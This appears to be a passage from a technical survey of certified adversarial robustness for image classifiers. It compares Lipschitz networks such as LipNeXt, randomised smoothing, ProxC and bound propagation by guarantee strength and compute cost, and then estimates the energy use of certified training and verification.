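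Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove the standard rule that the constant of two functions applied in turn is at most the product of their constants. For an affine layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and for ReLU it is 1.

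The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs, the bound is 4^10, or about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times too small.

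Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by W rotates or reflects it without changing its length, so the product of the Lipschitz constants for a stack of orthogonal layers is exactly 1.

The earlier two-input example has this structure. Its first layer, which computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so its Lipschitz constant is √2. Adding the two ReLU outputs also has constant √2, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most 2. The output is 0 at the centre, so it cannot exceed 2 within a distance of 1, and it equals 2 at the input (1, 0). The corners of the box are √2 from the centre, so the output is at most 2.83 over the whole box, compared with bounds of 3 from DeepPoly and 4 from IBP.

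ReLU sets negative values to zero, which loses some of the change in output that the Lipschitz bound allows. Many Lipschitz networks therefore use activations that preserve the length of the vector, such as sorting pairs of values or taking absolute values.

Training has to increase the margins as well, since a network with K = 1 can have margins close to zero. The usual approach adds about √2·K·ε to the logits of the wrong classes, or subtracts it from the logit of the correct class, before computing the loss. This adds almost no computation to a training step.

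### The cost of keeping matrices orthogonal

An ordinary gradient step destroys orthogonality, and restoring it takes extra computation. The simplest remedy is to penalize non-orthogonal weights, but this leaves them only approximately orthogonal. Most methods instead compute each orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters. Brau and colleagues note that this calculation is part of every forward and backward pass during training. After training, most methods can store the finished matrices, so prediction takes no more computation than usual.

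Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. Some methods apply a Fourier transform to the image and make the matrix at each frequency orthogonal, which adds a forward and an inverse transform to every layer.

Researchers disagree about how much the training overhead matters. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes it as limited, while *Orthogonium* (2026), which presents a software library of such layers, calls training expensive. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) regard the overhead as a major reason earlier Lipschitz networks stayed small, mostly at 32 million parameters or fewer.

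### How LipNeXt reduces that cost

LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and changes them only by multiplying them by other orthogonal matrices. The optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality. It turns the rest into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ, meaning that flipping Δ across its diagonal reverses every sign. The new weights are the old weights times the matrix exponential of Δ:

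exp(Δ) = I + Δ + Δ²/2 + Δ³/6 + …

This exponential is always orthogonal, and so is the product. Computing the exponential exactly takes too long, but Δ is small because large networks train with small learning rates. LipNeXt therefore cuts off the exponential's power series after the Δ² term when the norm of Δ is below 0.05, and keeps one or two more terms for larger updates. It computes the full exponential only if the norm reaches 1. According to Hu and colleagues, the truncated series adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

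In two dimensions, exp(Δ) is a rotation by an angle θ, and cutting off its power series after the Δ² term stretches every vector by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4). For θ = 0.03, the stretch is about one part in ten million. After 100,000 such updates it would reach about 1%, so LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

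The extra multiplications add relatively little computation because a whole batch shares them. Suppose a batch has 256 images, each with 196 positions, and a layer stores 4,096 numbers (channels) per position. In an ordinary training step, the forward pass multiplies about 50,000 vectors by the weight matrix, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much work. Five extra multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices add about 14% to the total.

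LipNeXt also replaces convolution. A filter with two weights p and q computes p·x_i + q·x_{i−1} at each position i. It preserves the length of every input only if p² + q² = 1 and pq = 0, so one weight must be 0 and the other 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and flip the sign of its values.

Hu and colleagues state the same result for single-channel filters of any size when the image wraps around at its edges. This is too general, since the filter (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2) also preserves length on a ring of four pixels. The result does hold for filters no wider than about half the image, which includes those normally used. LipNeXt's shifts preserve length in any case.

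LipNeXt shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift mix the channels, so information spreads across the image over many layers. The shift has no weights and needs no multiplications. Without the shift, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because information about where features were is then lost.

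### Why ordinary attention does not fit

Attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. For example, suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, a and −a, and each token's query, key and value equal that number. The first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the average of the three values, which is 0. A small change to the first token shifts weight between the other two, and its output changes by about (2a² + 1)/3 times as much as the token did. This factor is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and it grows without limit as a increases.

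Because pixel values are bounded, a vision transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant on real images, but it can be too large for a useful certificate. Researchers have replaced the products in attention with squared distances, which give a finite constant even for unbounded inputs. However, Brau and colleagues note that the resulting bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) lists two small vision transformers with Lipschitz certificates, which reach certified accuracies of 17.3% and 21.7% on ImageNet at radius 0.14 (36/255).

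### ImageNet results and training time

LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at that radius. The table compares it with earlier convolutional Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each pair of figures gives natural and then certified accuracy, in percent. Times are for eight H100 cards, and a dash marks a figure that Hu and colleagues do not list.

| Model | Parameters | Extra generated images | Minutes per epoch | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
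|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 5.3 | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | – | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 10.5 | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | – | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 8.9 | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 17.8 | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 36/255, the larger LipNeXt has a certified accuracy 3.6 points higher than BRONet trained on the same data. It is only half a point ahead of BRONet trained with generated images, although LipNeXt has over 20 times as many parameters. The gain is larger at radius 1, where certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's and natural accuracy is more than twice as high.

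Each epoch for the larger model takes about 2.4 GPU-hours, so 100 epochs take about 240. The billion-parameter model trains faster than BRONet, which is less than a tenth of its size. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers in higher precision, while LipNeXt can use 16-bit numbers throughout. LiResNet needed 32-bit numbers because 16-bit training occasionally overflowed.

Size probably explains much of the gain on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters and a BRONet with 68 million had similar certified accuracy at radius 36/255 (71.2% and 70.6%), though the gap widened to 3.4 points at 108/255. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide, with about 16 times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain.

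Larger networks also need more data. On CIFAR-10, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised natural accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated training images, a 512-million-parameter version reached 92.7% natural accuracy, with certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

### Randomised smoothing

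Randomised smoothing places no limits on the network's design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the standard version in 2019. It adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the classifier on the result, and repeats this many times. The class with the most votes is the prediction. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the underlying classifier's answer on a single image. (Gaussian Loss Smoothing, by contrast, adds noise to the weights during training.)

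Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, restate the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Most programs use the simpler version R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is safe because p_B is at most 1 − p_A.

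If a flat boundary separates two classes and the image is on the correct side at distance R from the boundary, the noise leaves it on that side with probability Φ(R/σ). Setting this probability equal to p_A and solving for R gives the simpler version of the formula. A flat boundary is the worst case, so for any classifier with the same p_A, the vote stays the same at least up to distance R.

Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz certificate too. After the transformation Φ⁻¹, each class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever network produced the votes. More noise lowers the constant but makes the images harder to classify.

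The exact value of p_A is unknown, so the program computes a lower confidence bound on it from the vote counts. With the usual setting, the bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains.

### How many samples a certificate needs

The standard number is 100,000 noisy copies per image. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the copies get the label "cat". The lower bound on p_A is then 0.897, Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.26, and the radius is 0.63. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 1.91. The same calculation for smaller samples gives:

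| Noisy copies | Radius if 90% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

Most of the noisy copies therefore only help to certify large radii. If 90% of an image's copies get the same label, using a hundred times as many copies raises the certified radius by about an eighth.

Lin and colleagues timed the standard method with 100,000 copies on an A100 card at 9.8 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds on ImageNet. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take about 1,700 GPU-hours. Researchers usually certify a small subset instead, such as the 500 images used in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

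Random sampling certifies more images than LipNeXt. Zargarbashi and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard network with about 26 million parameters, and 2,000 copies per image. They certified 56.1% of 2,048 ImageNet images at radius 0.14, about 15 percentage points more than the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. At radius 1, Lin and colleagues report 34.6% for the standard sampling method and 22.4% for LipNeXt.

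These results depend on training the classifier on noisy images. When Lin and colleagues left out that step, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 0.4% even at radius 0, because an ordinary classifier cannot recognise the noisy copies.

### Putting a denoiser in front of a ready-made classifier

A denoiser lets smoothing use an existing classifier unchanged. This network removes the noise from each noisy copy of the image before the classifier labels it. The smoothing theorem holds for any function from images to labels, so it applies to the denoiser and classifier together. Salman and colleagues proposed this in 2020, and in 2022 Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that already learns to remove noise, as the denoiser.

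Zargarbashi and colleagues ran such a pipeline with a diffusion model and BEiT-L, a large vision transformer. With 10,000 copies per image, it certified 55.2% of ImageNet images at radius 0.25 and 48.2% at 0.75. The noise-trained ResNet-50 certified 53.6% and 41.1% at the same radii with 2,000 copies. The denoiser makes smoothing possible for a large transformer without retraining it, but every copy has to pass through two large networks.

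At radius 0.25, the vote was provably stable for 79.0% of the images. A certificate shows only that the answer will not change within that radius, and almost a quarter of all images had a certificate for a wrong label.

### Attempts to reduce the sampling

Sampling is the main obstacle to using randomized smoothing. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls smoothing the state of the art for large networks but notes that certification typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of samples. Some methods reduce sampling without changing the guarantee. One from 2024 uses confidence bounds that stay valid while sampling continues, so the program can stop as soon as it has enough evidence. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds with almost the same certified accuracy.

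*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* presents a method that certifies a larger radius from the same number of samples. The simpler formula for the radius counts every vote against the winner as a vote for one rival. If the winner has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 5%, this formula gives no certificate, while the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 for σ = 0.5. The full formula requires bounds that hold for all 1,000 classes at once, and the standard correction divides the allowed error of 0.1% among them. The new method typically divides it among the equivalent of three to five classes, which gives tighter bounds from the same 10,000 samples.

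Lin and colleagues replace the noisy forward passes with an approximation. They run the network once, treat it as linear near the image, and derive an approximate distribution of the class probabilities, from which they can quickly draw 100,000 samples. This cuts the time to certify an ImageNet image to 10.8 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, it cuts the time for a CIFAR-10 image from 691 seconds to 1.4.

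These certificates are doubtful, however, because the samples come from the approximation rather than the network. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the new method reports 85.4% certified accuracy at radius 0, while real sampling finds 8.4%. Both methods are meant to estimate the same vote, and real sampling measures it directly. Lin and colleagues prove that the approximation is accurate when the logits vary little under the noise, but the noise in this test evidently changes the predictions greatly.

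Zargarbashi and colleagues openly weaken the guarantee instead. Their method, ProxC, first runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images, then chooses a confidence threshold that noisy copies of images without a certificate rarely exceed. For a new image, ProxC draws one noisy copy and approves the prediction if the classifier's confidence exceeds the threshold.

The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are both approved and given a label that an attack has changed. An attacker can make a false approval more likely, so the threshold has to meet a stricter target. For σ = 0.5 and radius 0.14, the target is a false-approval rate of 2.7%, which a change to the image can raise to at most 5%. At radius 0.75, the target is below 0.1%. No threshold can meet this target with 500 calibration images, because the formula counts the future image as one possible error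 and so can't establish a rate below 1/501, or 0.2%.

On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ProxC cuts the certification step from 1,950 forward passes to one. Choosing the label still takes 50 passes, one for each copy of the image in the vote, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. Certified accuracy drops from 56.1% to 48.5% at this radius, and from 47.6% to 28.0% at radius 0.5. Running the full certification step whenever ProxC rejects an image recovers the lost certificates but raises the average to 829 passes.

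### What each method guarantees

| Method | Changes covered | Strength of the guarantee | Forward passes per image | Suitable networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP and other verifiers | box (ℓ∞) | certain | about two for IBP, far more for a search | networks whose operations the verifier supports |
| Lipschitz bound | Euclidean (ℓ2) | certain if K is correct | 1 | networks built to have a known K |
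| Randomised smoothing | Euclidean (ℓ2) | holds with a probability of 99.9% for each image | usually 1,000 to 100,000 | any classifier that copes with noise |
| ProxC | Euclidean (ℓ2) | limits the average error over many inputs | 51 | as for smoothing, with sample images for calibration |

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses even with an error rate below 0.1%, and that lowering the rate would take far more samples. The sampling formula does not support the second claim. If all samples get the same label, cutting the allowed error from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius takes only twice as many samples. If 90% of 100,000 samples get the same label, the same reduction leaves the radius at 0.63 with no extra samples. The allowed error can be made very small, though never zero.

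ProxC's 5% limit, by contrast, is an average over inputs, so the rate for a rare class can exceed 5%. The guarantee also no longer holds if the images in use differ from those in the calibration set.

A Lipschitz certificate is guaranteed to hold only if the program computes K correctly. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that a formal check found in the code of GloRo, an earlier method. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples for more images than it had left uncertified. A common method for estimating how much a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt's 16-bit arithmetic makes its constant depend on rounding throughout training.

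Smoothing also moves computation from training to prediction. Training uses noisy images and needs no bounds, so a step takes about T. A 90-epoch run on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images takes roughly as much computation as 350 million forward passes, the same number needed to certify 3,500 images with 100,000 noisy copies each. A Lipschitz network instead needs extra computation during training, but only one forward pass per certificate afterwards.

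Neither Lipschitz bounds nor random sampling is the best choice for ℓ∞ perturbations. Mao and colleagues compared their certified networks with published CIFAR-10 results for adaptive randomised smoothing, a 2024 method they describe as the best smoothing method for ℓ∞. Across six noise levels, its best certified accuracy at radius 2/255 was 52.0%, compared with 64.4% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255 it was 14.6%, compared with 35.4%. The smoothed networks also had lower natural accuracy at those noise levels.

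The gap is similar for LipNeXt. Its 512-million-parameter version reached 55.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 108/255, and a ball of that radius contains a box of radius 1.95/255. MTL-IBP certifies almost 9 points more at a box radius of 2/255, with a far smaller network and no generated images, although LipNeXt's natural accuracy is 14 points higher.

Bound propagation, by contrast, works poorly for Euclidean perturbations. Mao and colleagues explain that the shape of a Euclidean ball is difficult to track through affine and ReLU layers. A box that encloses a ball of radius 1 would contain every possible image, since each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

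Smoothing can also certify models against changes to text. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a smoothed language model that sorts news articles into four topics. It certified 84.7% of the articles against one inserted token, but only 14.5% against five.

### Why this does not make DeepPoly training scale

LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal. Orthogonality depends only on the weights, so the program enforces it once per update, separately for each layer. DeepPoly has to repeat its back-substitution for every image, so LipNeXt's two billion parameters are not evidence that training with DeepPoly bounds could reach a similar size.

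In the earlier example with seven layers of 1,000 neurons, five extra matrix multiplications per weight matrix require 35 billion individual multiplications per update, whatever the batch size. DeepPoly needs 42 billion for each image, or over 5 trillion for a batch of 128. Doubling the depth doubles the extra work for orthogonal matrices but roughly quadruples the work for DeepPoly.

Measured training times show the same contrast. An epoch of LipNeXt with two billion parameters takes 2.4 GPU-hours on H100 cards for 1.3 million images. An epoch of CNN5, which has only about 300,000 parameters, takes 2.2 GPU-hours using DeepPoly with smoothed gradients on slower L4 cards, for 50,000 much smaller images.

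LipNeXt avoids this work by describing the network much more coarsely, with a single constant. That constant has to hold for every possible input, so LipNeXt cannot, as DeepPoly does, take advantage of neurons that are stable around a particular image. The network must also follow the Lipschitz design from the start, so this method cannot certify an existing transformer. Smoothing can, because it does not analyze the network's layers. For the same reason, its success on a model that large does not show how much computation bounding the layers would take.

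## Energy use and the environmental objection

Certified training and verification use more electricity than ordinary training and testing. Balauca and colleagues, who develop certified training methods, raise this concern in the impact statement of their paper on training with smoothed DeepPoly bounds. They warn that certification would "consume more energy if used for large-scale models", which could harm the environment. They also warn that certified models could give users a false sense of security if attackers make changes that the certificates do not cover.

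Balauca and colleagues do not quantify the second harm. Researchers in software verification, which proves properties of ordinary computer programs, have raised a similar concern. Beyer and Wendler (2020), in *CPU Energy Meter*, count verification algorithms among the most resource-intensive computing tasks. In a talk on the same subject, Beyer (2021) called for "green" verification and complained that researchers did not know how much energy they were using.

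### From GPU-hours to kilowatt-hours

Published running times allow a rough estimate for neural networks:

energy = GPU-hours × average power of one GPU × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity a whole data centre uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other overheads use half as much electricity as the computing equipment.

Papers rarely report average power, so estimates usually use the manufacturer's rating instead. Nvidia rates the L4 at 72 watts. The table uses this figure for runs by Balauca and colleagues (the first four rows) and by Mao and colleagues (the last two), and excludes data-centre overhead. One kilowatt-hour (kWh) runs a 1,000-watt heater for an hour.

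| Run on L4 cards | GPU-hours | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, CNN5, MNIST | 0.17 | 0.012 kWh |
| DeepPoly with smoothing, CNN5, MNIST | 70 | 5.0 kWh |
| DeepPoly with smoothing, CNN5, CIFAR-10 | 350 | 25 kWh |
| PGPE, one week on eight cards | 1,344 | 97 kWh |
| MTL-IBP, CNN7, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 10 | 0.7 kWh |
| Certifying that MTL-IBP network | 75 | 5.4 kWh |

Some PGPE runs lasted longer than a week, so 97 kWh is not the maximum for that method.

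Runs on more powerful cards used more energy. Training DeepPoly with smoothing on TinyImageNet took 880 GPU-hours on A100 cards, which Nvidia rates at 250 or 400 watts depending on the version, so it used between 220 and 350 kWh. The tuning searches by Kaulen and colleagues took about 7,500 hours on H100 cards, rated at 350 to 700 watts, or roughly 2,600 to 5,300 kWh. Tuning used far more energy than any single training run in the table.

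### How accurate these estimates are

Rated power is an upper limit that many training runs never reach. Del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *How to use model architecture and training environment to estimate the energy*, measured the electricity used to train six ordinary image classifiers, repeating each set-up 30 times, and compared the results with common estimation methods. Multiplying rated power by running time consistently overestimated the energy used. Scaling the rated power by how busy the GPU was, as a popular online calculator does, reduced the typical error only from 159 to 133 kilojoules (a kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules).

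The error can be large for small networks. When del Rey and colleagues trained MobileNet V2, a compact image classifier, on an Nvidia RTX 3090, the average draw was 149 watts, less than half the card's 350-watt rating, and the GPU was active only 23% of the time. IBP training of CNN5 also left most of an L4's capacity unused, so the 0.012 kWh in the table is probably too high. DeepPoly did about three times as many multiplications per second on each card and probably drew more power. If so, the two methods differ somewhat more in energy than in GPU-hours.

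The evidence conflicts on whether multiples of T can be converted directly into energy. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Sustainability Analysis of Deep Neural Network*, trained about 20 image classifiers and found that energy rose linearly with the number of multiplications on a given card and dataset. Del Rey and colleagues found no linear relationship. In their tests, the network VGG16 needed over 50 times as many operations per image as MobileNet V2 but used less than three times as much energy (0.39 joules per image compared with 0.14).

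Image size may explain the disagreement. Yin and colleagues enlarged every image to 224 × 224 pixels, which gives a GPU plenty of work, while del Rey and colleagues used 50 × 50 images for this comparison. CIFAR-10 images are smaller still, at 32 × 32. For the networks in most research on certified training, measured time is therefore a better guide to energy use than a count of operations.

Other omissions make the table's figures too low. They leave out the rest of the computer, and an L4 draws so little power that the processor and 377 gigabytes of memory in Mao and colleagues' machine could easily draw as much as the card. They also exclude failed experiments, data-centre overhead and the energy used to make the hardware. The true figures could be several times higher, or lower for a small network that leaves the card mostly idle.

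Even so, certified training with bounds that take little compute appears to use about as much energy per image as ordinary training of common classifiers. Training with MTL-IBP used about 0.3 joules per image over eight million images, counting repeats, which is within the range del Rey and colleagues measured for ordinary training. Training with DeepPoly and smoothing used about 11 joules per image on a much smaller network. The comparison is rough because the graphics cards, images and networks differ.

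### What the same factors would mean for a large model

del Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as 72 homes emit in a year. At 0.43 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, close to the US average at the time, that corresponds to about 1.3 million kWh. More recent models have used much more. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, on H100 cards rated at 700 watts. Multiplying the two gives 21.6 million kWh, over three million times as much as training and certifying the MTL-IBP network.

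The table gives the energy, in millions of kilowatt-hours, that such a run would use if a developer could replace every step with a certified one.

| Factor | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 1.3 | 22 |
| 2 (IBP) | 2.6 | 43 |
| 4 (CROWN-IBP with loss fusion) | 5.2 | 86 |
| 200 (DeepPoly compared with IBP) | 260 | 4,300 |

The factor of 200 is the measured ratio of DeepPoly's training time to IBP's on CNN5. DeepPoly takes about 400 times as long as ordinary training, and using that factor instead would double the figures in the last row.

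A factor of two or four would matter at this scale. Even IBP would add over 21 million kWh to the Llama run, before any tuning or verification. The number of training steps might also rise, because certified training makes many passes through the images, partly so that the perturbation radius can grow slowly. Developers usually train a large language model on most of its text only once or a few times, and it is unclear how a slowly growing radius would fit into such a run.

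The last row is not a realistic forecast, because 200 times the GPU-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B would keep 100,000 H100 cards busy for seven years. The factor would also rise above 200, because DeepPoly's work grows relative to an ordinary forward pass as networks get wider and deeper. For a fully connected network with Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers and width of 16,384, the earlier formula n(L − 1)/2 gives a ratio of about one million each for the lower and upper bounds.

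Applying that ratio to the energy of the Llama run gives about 22 trillion kWh, most of the electricity the world generates in a year. The calculation is crude, since a transformer is not a stack of fully connected layers. But it shows that nobody will cause these emissions, because the run would be impossible long before its environmental effects became a concern.

Even the factor of two is hypothetical for language models. A program could compute IBP bounds for a model of this size, but they would be far too wide to prove anything unless training narrowed them, which might not be possible without ruining the model. Zhang and colleagues certified GPT-2 medium, which has about a thousandth as many parameters, only against changes too small to replace a single word. For image classifiers, factors of two to four are realistic.

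### Energy used at every prediction

Training happens once, but a deployed model may make millions of predictions a day. This matters most for randomised smoothing, which needs many forward passes for every certificate.

Yin and colleagues found that the backward pass uses up to a little over twice as much energy as the forward pass, so a forward pass uses roughly a third or more of the energy of an ordinary training step. Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies therefore uses at least as much energy as training on about 30,000 images.

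Lin and colleagues took 123.5 seconds on an A100 to certify one ImageNet photograph with that many copies. At 400 watts, that uses about 14 watt-hours. A service that certified a million photographs a day would use about 14,000 kWh daily, and in about three months it would use more energy than GPT-3's training run did.

Using fewer copies reduces the total almost in proportion. The same service would need roughly 270 kWh a day with the 2,000 copies that Zargarbashi and colleagues used, and about 7 kWh with the 51 passes of their ProxC method, which gives a weaker guarantee. A Lipschitz network would need only one pass per photograph.

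Branch-and-bound verifiers also use energy for each new input. Certifying the MTL-IBP network took an average of 27 seconds per test image, or about half a watt-hour on an L4. The average for new images would be higher, because Mao and colleagues could skip test images that the network misclassified, which a deployed system can't do without knowing the correct labels.

A single IBP pass certifies over half of the CIFAR-10 test images on the IBP-trained network but almost none on the MTL-IBP network. The MTL-IBP network may therefore be a poor choice for a service that has to certify every input, even though it has the highest certified accuracy. The IBP-trained network saves energy but misclassifies many more unmodified images.

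### Replies to the objection

Research on certified training accounts for a negligible part of the energy that AI uses. Training and certifying the MTL-IBP network used about 6 kWh, and the energy behind GPT-3 would have been enough to repeat this about 200,000 times. Even the tuning searches by Kaulen and colleagues used less than half a percent of GPT-3's total. But Balauca and colleagues warn about large-scale use, and today's small totals don't show that energy use would stay small at that scale.

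A better reply is that large-scale use would have to rely on bounds that take only a few times T per training step, because methods that take hundreds of times T are too slow to be widely adopted. This answers the most alarming version of the objection, but it leaves out tuning and verification, which used more energy than training in the CIFAR-10 examples.

Much of the verification energy goes into a few hard images. On the IBP-trained network for CIFAR-10, the IBP bounds alone certify 54.2% of the test images, and the full set of verifiers raises this to 56.0%, or 177 more images. Certification used about 2.6 kWh, nearly all of it on images that the IBP bounds could not certify. This works out to around 50 kilojoules per additional certificate. Skipping the complete verifier here would save most of that energy and lower certified accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the MTL-IBP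 network, skipping it would lose 41 points, so a shorter time limit makes more sense. Kaulen and colleagues saved more than four fifths of the verification time this way without losing any of their best trade-offs.

Users can also save energy without changing the bounds. Yin and colleagues trained ResNet18 on an RTX 4070 at 23 different power limits. Compared with the highest setting, a limit of 170 watts cut energy use by a fifth and lengthened training from 245 to 259 seconds. They ran each setting once, on one small task, so the best limit for certified training could be quite different. Del Rey and colleagues found that larger batches reduced energy use considerably, but they may lower the accuracy of certified training.

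A proof might also save energy by replacing repeated tests. Developers have to test again whenever someone invents a better attack, but a valid proof covers every attack within the perturbation radius, including future ones.

Saving the energy of repeated attacks is a weak argument for certification. Mao and colleagues ran 24 attack steps on each of eight million images during the ten hours of MTL-IBP training. At that speed, an attack on all 10,000 test images takes at most 45 seconds, while certification took 75 hours. The energy used for one certification could run about 6,000 such attacks, or 60 attacks that each took a hundred times as long. The proof also becomes invalid as soon as someone retrains the network, and it doesn't cover errors outside the certified boxes, which still need testing. The good reason to certify a network is that no number of failed attacks can provide the same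 assurance as a proof.

Whether that assurance is worth the electricity depends on the use. A few kilowatt-hours are trivial for a network that helps steer an aircraft, but they are harder to justify where a wrong label does little harm, particularly if the owner retrains the network every day.

### How software verification competitions report energy

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) shows that organisers can measure energy use on a large scale. It tests programs that look for errors in C and Java software or prove that there are none. Beyer (2021), in *Software Verification*, reports that one complete run of that year's competition included 163,177 verification attempts and used 470 days of processor time and 126 kWh of processor energy.

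Beyer also published a ranking of "green verifiers" by energy used per point scored. The competition awards two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly identified error. The worst figure in the ranking fell from 2,200 joules per point in 2020 to 630 in 2021. An L4 GPU at its rated power uses 630 joules in about nine seconds.

The organisers obtained these figures with CPU Energy Meter, which reads energy counters built into common Intel processors. External meters require extra hardware, often have low resolution and are hard to use on shared machines. Beyer and Wendler built their tool into BenchExec, a program that many researchers already used to measure running time and memory.

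*CPU Energy Meter* reports that a verifier's measured energy use did not necessarily correlate with its processor time, and warns that treating the two as equivalent leads to wrong conclusions. The estimates for neural networks above have the same problem because they all assume constant power.

A published energy figure can also leave out most of the computation. The 126 kWh covers only the final verification run. The 2021 competition used about eight years of processor time, including trial runs and the checking of results. At the same energy per hour, that would be roughly 780 kWh, six times the published figure. Papers on certified training also leave out computation when they report the final run but not the tuning.

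SV-COMP has since grown, but its latest report, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), gives less information about energy and measures efficiency in processor time. One complete verification run took nine years of processor time, and trial runs and checking brought the total to 88 years. At the 2021 rate, that total would use about 8,600 kWh, more than the estimate for the neural network tuning searches by Kaulen and colleagues.

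Yin and colleagues read the power draw of rented Nvidia GPUs every two milliseconds through Nvidia's software, so the method does not require owning the hardware. Researchers could measure the energy used by neural network verification in much the same way. The organisers of VNN-COMP, who also rent their machines, could probably record GPU energy alongside each result.

The energy used by a full training run can be estimated from a short measurement. del Rey and colleagues found that power draw had settled by the tenth epoch in at least 90% of their runs. When they measured five later epochs and scaled up to the full run, the typical error was 7 to 11 kilojoules, less than a tenth of the error when estimating from rated power. This method should work for IBP and DeepPoly, because the number of operations per epoch does not depend on the perturbation radius. It would not work for branch-and-bound,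 where one image can take thousands of times as long as another, so a verifier's energy use has to be measured over the whole run.

A ranking by energy per certified image can favor a network that certifies fewer images. By the estimates above, training and certification together used about 1,800 joules per certified image for the IBP network and 3,400 for the MTL-IBP network, so IBP would rank first although it certifies 842 fewer images. Each additional image that MTL-IBP certified required about 14,000 joules. SV-COMP avoided this problem by publishing its green ranking beside the official one, which depended on the score alone.
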